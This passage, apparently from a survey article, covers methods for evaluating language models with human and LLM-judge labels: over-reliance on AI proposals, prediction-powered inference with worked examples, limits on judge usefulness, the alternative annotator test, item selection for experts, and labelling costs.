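3. If the two agreed on every value and unit and neither asked for help, their answer was final. This settled 83 reports.
4. The other 56 reports went to four experts, who worked in two pairs. The pairs agreed completely on 28 reports, and all four experts settled the last 28 in a discussion.

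Experts therefore had to handle only 40% of the reports. In 97% of cases they chose a value that one of the non-experts had already given. The experts saw both non-experts' answers and had to say which was right, which makes the 97% less impressive. About half of the reports contained no valid figures, so many of the agreements probably concern blank entries.

The bigger uncertainty is about the 83 reports that no expert saw. Two non-experts who start from the same GPT-4 output can accept the same mistake, and in the related experiment on emissions tables, crowdworkers missed most of the errors that broke a rule about valid figures. The non-experts here were much better trained, but Beck and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may have tended to confirm what the model extracted, and they advise users with doubts to use only the reports that experts reviewed. Experts could estimate how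 many shared mistakes remain by labeling a random sample of the other reports from scratch.

### Asking people for something other than a score

Checking an emissions figure is a small, definite task, but evaluators of language models often want a score for a long answer. Dietz argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that both usual ways of involving people in such scoring fail. If people approve or correct an LLM judge's scores, the scores bias their judgment, and under time pressure they simply approve them. If people grade without help, their labels are independent but the task is too hard. They must apply a complicated set of criteria to produce one number, and they overlook things, interpret the criteria differently or lose interest. Dietz makes an exception for highly paid assessors such as NIST's.

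The proposed alternative is for people to list the pieces of information, or "nuggets", that a good answer needs, and for a model to look for them in the answers. For the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, a physician might list the risk to the kidneys, that the risk depends on the type of tablet, and the advice to ask a pharmacist. A model could then search a thousand replies for these points. The physician sees no proposed score and doesn't have to grade whole replies. Dietz's group is also working on ways to help people write nuggets, and to match known nuggets to replies in advance so that people don't have to keep reading similar text.

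This division of labour is plausible, but the post argues for a method that Dietz is developing and reports no experiment comparing it with the other two. The method has the same weakness as the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, since a reply is not penalised for omitting a point that nobody listed. The model can also make bad matches, such as accepting a vague remark about side effects as a warning about the kidneys, so someone still has to label a sample of matches without seeing the model's decisions.

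Dietz's objection to unaided grading also applies less to short items. The DeepMind crowdworkers, who judged single sentences, did reasonably well without help. Splitting a long answer into sentences can often make it easier to grade, but graders can't tell from separate sentences what the answer left out.

### Interfaces that limit over-reliance

When people have to see a model's verdict, the simplest safeguard is to make them judge first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. One group saw a supposed AI's assessment before judging, and the other saw it afterwards. The assessment was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Across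 the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging.

Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which answering before seeing advice also helped. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and then gave a final estimate. They were less accurate without an algorithm. In the other, people looked for the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate. They were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had answered before seeing it, though it still misled some of them.

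None of these tasks involved labelling a language model's output, but the principle should apply there too. Judging first also gives the evaluator both an independent label and a revised one to compare, to measure how far the proposal changed people's judgements, as the annotators' first judgements allowed in *WhoSaidIt*. This design can make labels more accurate but not cheaper, because people do all the labelling themselves and then spend extra time on the proposal.

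Showing raters only evidence avoids this second step. The DeepMind experiment directly supports this approach, at least for inexperienced raters. The evidence can still bias them, because a model that has misunderstood a claim may select quotations that support its mistake.

AI assistance can also show several alternatives, so that workers don't anchor on a single proposal. The DeepMind researchers tried this with two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. Workers did not over-rely on the arguments, but did not benefit from them either. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Shorter or better arguments might help workers.

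Using proposals from different models could also reduce bias towards any one model. In Zouhar and colleagues' assisted method, GPT-4 marked errors for translators to review, and GPT-4's own translations ranked first. They therefore suggest using two different models to mark errors, but did not test this. They also advise against using their assisted labels to evaluate automatic measures of translation quality, because the labels would be biased towards the measure that supplied the marks.

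Warning people that the AI can err takes less work than any of these, but seems to help little while they are looking at wrong advice. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of image. People made errors on 4% of those images without the AI's advice, 35% with it, and 32% with both the advice and a warning. The warning made a larger difference in the second phase of the experiment, when error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

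Evaluators can also insert known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Zouhar and colleagues included 12 corrupted translations in every 100 segments, with nonsense such as "squirrels are never" in the middle of a sentence about a meeting, and deliberately left the nonsense out of the AI's marks. Translators who saw those marks still flagged the corrupted words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for translators who worked without AI. However, they scored the corrupted version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for translators without AI. These mixed results don't settle whether the AI's marks made translators less careful in general or its omissions misled them.

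Seeded errors may also make reviewers more sceptical. Translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a corrupted one and 73% in the document just after. Zouhar and colleagues had no comparison group of translators without seeded errors, so it isn't clear whether seeding improves the final labels. In the emissions experiment, three wrong proposals at the start hardly changed how people treated the later ones. Seeding is better established as a test of reviewers than as a way to improve them, and it works only for errors the evaluator thought to plant.

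If a team can't have people judge every item before they see the AI's proposed label, it can have them do so for a random sample. This keeps most of any time saving, shows how far the proposals shift people's labels, and gives the team independent labels for statistically correcting the rest.

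## How can a few independent labels correct many cheap ones?

Suppose a team has 5,000 answers to evaluate, an LLM judge that can label all of them for a few dollars, and enough expert time for 200. The judge's labels may be biased, and the expert labels, though sound, are too few to give a precise score on their own. The team can use the 200 expert labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtract that error from the judge's score.

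This correction works only if the experts label without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the judge is worse at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, the correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name and extended it to many kinds of statistics. Its simplest version, for an average, comes from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. The evaluator takes the average of the cheap labels over all the items, then adds the average difference between expert and cheap labels on a random subset:

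$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the cheap label (1 for "accept", 0 for "reject"), $y$ is the expert label, $N$ is the number of items with cheap labels, and $n$ is the number that experts also labelled.

In the example, the judge accepts 80% of the 5,000 answers. The experts label 200 of them, chosen at random, with these results:

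| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 138 | 24 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 32 |

On these 200 answers, the judge accepts 162 (81%) and the experts accept 144 (72%). The judge's acceptance rate is therefore nine points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80% − 9% = 71%.

The team could instead ignore the judge and report the experts' 72%. That estimate is also unbiased, but it is less precise because a random sample can, by chance, contain too many easy answers. The judge accepted slightly more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that this sample was a little easy, and the correction adjusts for that.

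The standard error shows how much precision the team gains. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the items with expert labels are separate from the other $N$, but this makes little difference when $N$ is much larger than $n$. The variance is then approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

The first term depends on how much the judge's errors vary from item to item. The judge and the experts disagree on 30 of the 200 answers (15%), so the variance is 0.15 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142. The second term is tiny because $N$ is 5,000. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 expert labels alone. The team would need about 270 expert labels to reach 2.7 points without the judge, so adding the judge's 5,000 labels reduces the standard error about as much as adding 70 expert labels would.

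A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the expert labels alone. If judge and experts disagreed on 25% of the answers, with the same nine-point gap, the standard error would be 3.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' own average, with the weight depending on how informative the judge's labels are. If they are useless, the corrected estimate gets zero weight, leaving only the experts' average. In the original example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about two-thirds. The estimate becomes 71.3%, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, and the judge's labels add as much precision as nearly 110 more expert labels. The real gain would be slightly smaller, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same 200 answers.

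*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses another correction, which uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately. The judge accepts 138 of the 144 answers that experts accept (96%) and 24 of the 56 that they reject (43%). If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, the judge should accept a share of 0.96$\theta$ + 0.43(1 − $\theta$). Setting this equal to 80% gives a $\theta$ of about 70%, close to the other estimate. This method needs many more expert labels when the judge is only slightly better than chance, because the two acceptance rates are then almost equal and small errors in them have a large effect on the estimate.

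### What the experts must not see

Now suppose the team shows the experts the judge's label for each of the 200 answers, perhaps to save time. If the experts adopt the judge's label in 36% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, as the earlier calculation suggested for assessors who checked citations, about 19 disagreements remain instead of 30. The gap shrinks from nine points to less than six, and the corrected estimate rises from 71% to about 74%.

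The calculation doesn't reveal this. The result looks more precise, because fewer disagreements mean a smaller variance, and the standard error falls from 2.7 points to 2.2. Collecting more reviewed labels makes the problem worse by narrowing the interval around a biased estimate. If the true share is 71% and the experts review 2,000 answers in this way, the 95% interval runs from about 72.5% to 76% and excludes the true value. Some of the concessions may correct the experts' own mistakes, but a team with only reviewed labels can't tell how many.

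The judge must also be independent of the experts' labels. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the method remains valid when the predictions are poor, but not when they depend on the data used for the correction. A team therefore can't tune the judge's prompt on the same 200 answers it uses for the correction.

Finally, the subset has to represent the whole. Labels from last month's version of a model measure the judge's error on that version, and the judge may overrate a new version more because of how it writes.

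### Comparing two models

The last problem is particularly serious when a team compares models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are more fragile than single scores because a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of model A's answers and 78% of model B's. It overrates A by nine points and B by three, perhaps because A's answers are longer, so the true scores are 71% for A and 75% for B. A team that measured the error only on A's answers and subtracted nine points from both scores would get 71% and 69%, and choose the wrong model.

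Each model therefore needs its own expert labels, and the uncertainty in both corrections adds to the uncertainty of the comparison. With 200 labels for each model and a standard error of 2.7 points for each score, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points if the two samples are independent. A true difference of four points would often be indistinguishable from chance.

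### Why the strongest models gain least

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labelling any such correction could save. They considered accept-or-reject labels, a random sample with expert labels, and every method that gives an unbiased estimate from such data. However many cheap labels there are, the expert labels become more valuable by a factor of at most

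$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the cheap labels and the experts'. In the example of the 5,000 answers, $\rho$ is about 0.61 and the factor is 1.58. The 200 expert labels could therefore never be worth more than about 316, even if the judge labelled a billion answers.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge agrees with the experts on at least 50% of items, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the factor is at most two. This condition often holds for the strongest models, since any available judge may be weaker than the model it evaluates.

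When mistakes are rare, a judge can agree with experts on most answers and still add little information. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. The judge wrongly rejects 40 of those and wrongly accepts 30 of the 50 bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 93% of answers, but only 20 of its 60 rejections are correct. The correlation between its labels and the experts' is 0.33, so using the judge increases the effective number of expert labels by a factor of at most 1.12, from 200 to 224.

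High agreement is therefore a poor sign of a useful judge. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepted a random 90% of its answers would agree with the experts on 82% of them. The judge's acceptance rate would match the model's accuracy, but its labels would contain no information about which answers are good.

A judge weaker than the models it grades can even rank them in reverse order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more right. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, because there are only two options. The judge therefore agrees with A on 95 questions and with B on 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and every model gets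 right all the questions that the judge does. Real rankings are less extreme, but the order of ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed considerably when Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with accept-or-reject labels, the factor stayed below two except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two on MMLU. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of its verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for models about as strong as the judge. The judges are now old, but the proof concerns the judge's ability relative to the evaluated model's, so the limit also applies to newer judges when they evaluate models that are newer still.

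The upper limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. Checking whether a medical reply mentions the kidneys is probably easier than writing a good reply, so a judge that applies physicians' criteria may save more expert time than one that has to decide whether the whole reply is sound.

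The same limit applies to any cheap label, including those from crowdworkers. In the SummEval data, the crowd's scores correlated at 0.04 with the experts', which gives a factor of 1.002, so 1,600 crowd ratings would have added almost nothing to the experts' scores. The largest LLM judge's correlation of 0.55 gives a factor of 1.43.

### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

Many researchers skip the correction and analyse a model's labels as if they were true. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from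 human labels with the result from a model's labels.

Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so 50% of the time. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in another 4%.

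Baumann and colleagues call such errors "LLM hacking", by analogy with "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. LLM hacking can happen by accident, because every researcher has to choose a model and a prompt, but it is also easy to do on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the model and prompt combinations they tried produced a significant result.

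These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The human labels come from samples too, so a result that is barely significant with one set of labels and just short of significance with the other counts as an error. Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, but they also occurred far from it. Models newer than GPT-4o may make fewer mistakes, but on one task even a model with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

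A judge that makes few errors can still distort a comparison if those errors favor one of the groups being compared. Suppose models A and B both give good answers 70% of the time. The judge labels all of A's answers correctly but wrongly accepts bad answers that make up 5% of B's total. It is wrong on only 2.5% of items overall, yet it scores B five points higher. With 200 answers from each model, that difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 from each, it is highly significant, even though the models are equally good. Cheap labels make large samples affordable, which makes it easier to mistake a small bias for a real difference.

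Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false positive rate to about 10%, compared with 30% or more when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Two methods related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false positives, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. Much of that gap arises because the uncorrected analysis understates its uncertainty and so finds more differences.

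On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to the right conclusion more often than the same 1,000 combined with model labels and a correction. In theory, a well-weighted correction should do no worse than human labels alone. One possible explanation, based on Dorner and colleagues' limit, is that the models' labels often added little information, so the noise from estimating the correction could outweigh the gain. With only a few human labels, adding a strong model's labels did help.

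### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some teams want permission to stop using human annotators altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the *alternative annotator test* for this decision. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann. For each item, count how many of the remaining annotators gave the same label as Ann and how many gave the same label as the LLM.
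2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM matched the others at least as well as Ann did, and the share on which Ann matched them at least as well as the LLM did. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than Ann's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. If it is, the LLM "wins" against Ann.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

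Suppose Ann, Ben and the LLM accept an answer and Cy rejects it. With Cy left out, the LLM matches Ann and Ben while Cy matches neither, so the LLM does better. With Ann left out, she and the LLM both match Ben but not Cy, so they tie.

The allowance represents the money and effort the LLM saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. If the shares over 100 items are 78% for the LLM and 84% for Ann, the LLM can win with an allowance of 0.2 but not with 0.1.

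The first version of the paper applied the test to six LLMs on ten datasets. Almost all of them passed on four datasets, and none passed on two others, including SummEval. Nearly every result depended on the allowance. Below 0.05, the LLMs failed on all but one dataset, and above 0.3 they passed almost everywhere. Passing therefore usually means only that the LLM is good enough for the price, not that it is as good as the people it replaces. The suggested allowance is also largest for experts, whose judgment may matter most.

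The test can also give misleading results when one label is much more common than the others. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed when rating the factual consistency of summaries, while stronger models failed. The human annotators had given the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the rare labels more heavily and testing each quality separately.

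The test compares the LLM with people one item at a time, so it does not show whether an average or a comparison will be correct. Baumann and colleagues found that LLMs that did well on the test could still lead to wrong conclusions. The test also requires annotators who have not seen the LLM's labels. A team whose LLM passes still needs a random sample of expert labels to publish a corrected score.

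### Which items experts should label

Experts who label a random sample spend most of their time on answers that the judge gets right, which can seem wasteful. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, sending people the items on which the model was least confident improved accuracy. But labels chosen this way will distort a correction unless the evaluator accounts for how they were chosen.

Suppose the judge is unsure about 1,000 of the 5,000 answers and too generous on them by 25 points. On the other 4,000 it is too generous by five points, so its overall error is nine points. If experts label 100 answers from each group, the average error in their sample is 15 points, and the corrected score is 65% instead of 71%. The remedy is to weight each group by its size:

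$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 25 + 4{,}000 \times 5}{5{,}000} = 9$$

The correction works only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for expert labeling. If experts label only the uncertain answers, no weighting can recover the judge's error on the rest. One method that Baumann and colleagues tested therefore selects mostly items predicted to contain errors but picks 10% at random. In their results, how items were chosen mattered much less than whether researchers corrected for the model's errors.

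Choosing uncertain items makes more sense when the aim is to get as many individual labels right as possible. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for labelling which documents are relevant to a search. An LLM's probabilities can be far from the real frequencies, so simply giving people the documents for which its two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities can miss the hard cases. For example, if only 10% of the documents that the LLM rates as 50% likely to be relevant are in fact relevant, those documents are easy cases, and the hard ones may be those that it rates at 90%.

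Their method therefore uses each new human label to adjust the LLM's probabilities, then uses the adjusted probabilities to choose the next document. When the budget runs out, the LLM labels the remaining documents using its adjusted probabilities. On four collections from TREC, the method almost always ranked search systems more accurately than the alternatives did with the same number of human labels.

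A third option is to choose items on which several models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used such items to improve the instructions that models follow when labelling. Their project classified what maths tutors say to students into 29 types of teaching move, or none. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 utterances using an early draft of the instructions, and the researchers picked out cases where the models gave many different labels. Two education experts then helped to revise the draft in three ways. The accuracy figures show how well the six models' combined labels, under each version of the instructions, matched 4,032 labels from the same experts:

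| How the instructions were revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft, unrevised | – | 53.4% |
| An LLM revised them alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited an LLM's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered an LLM's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised them over six months | about 300 hours, including other project work | 57.8% |

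In the most successful method, each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances without seeing any model's label, and an LLM then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. Having the experts edit an LLM's proposals took the least time but achieved almost nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that people contribute less when they start from a model's suggestion, although the experts also spent only a third as long on it.

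The study doesn't show that three hours of labelling can replace the six-month project. The experts had already finished that project, so they knew the hard cases, and labelling was the last of the three methods they used. An LLM also wrote the best instructions for other LLMs to read, whereas the experts had written theirs by hand. Most importantly, He and colleagues did not have the experts label 60 random utterances for comparison, so the study doesn't show that disputed items were a better choice than random ones. Disputed items are a sensible place to look for gaps in the instructions, but the evaluator still needs a separate random sample to measure the improved judge's accuracy.

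### What the designs cost

The prices in this comparison are assumptions. An expert label costs $8, which is about ten minutes at the hourly rate that GDPval's figures imply. A crowd label costs 50 cents, and each answer gets five of them. A judge's label costs one cent. The table applies these prices to the 5,000 answers, using the simple correction without weighting:

| Design | Cost | 95% margin from sampling | Systematic error |
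|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all answers | $50 | ±1 point | uncorrected |
| Crowd alone, all answers | $12,500 | ±1 point | uncorrected |
| Experts alone, 200 answers | $1,600 | ±6.2 points | none assumed |
| Experts alone, 272 answers | $2,176 | ±5.3 points | none assumed |
| Judge on all answers, experts on 200 | $1,650 | ±5.3 points | corrected |
| Crowd on all answers, experts on 200 | $14,100 | ±5.3 points | corrected |
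| Experts alone, all answers | $40,000 | ±1.2 points | none assumed |

The row that combines crowd and experts assumes that the crowd's majority labels are as informative as the judge's. Even with that assumption, the combination is poor value, because experts alone could label about 1,760 answers for the same $14,100 and bring the margin down to ±2.1 points.

Adding the judge is worthwhile because it costs $50 and does the work of 72 expert labels, which would cost $576. In general, cheap labels pay for themselves when

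$$N c < (\tau - 1)\, n\, e$$

where $c$ is the price of a cheap label, $e$ is the price of an expert label and $\tau$ is the factor by which the correction makes the expert labels more valuable, here 1.36. For the very strong model in the earlier example, where $\tau$ could not exceed 1.12, the judge would save at most $192 before its own cost. A day of staff time spent writing and testing the judge's prompt could cost more than that, so a team that needs only one score may do better to buy a few more expert labels. The judge becomes more attractive when the team can reuse the same prompt for many models, although it still has to pay for fresh expert labels each time.

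Using the judge alone costs the least and has a margin of error of only one point, but in this example it would give an estimate of 80% when the best estimate is 71%. Showing the experts the judge's labels might reduce the $1,600 cost if it made them faster, but the correction would then remove only about two-thirds of the error.
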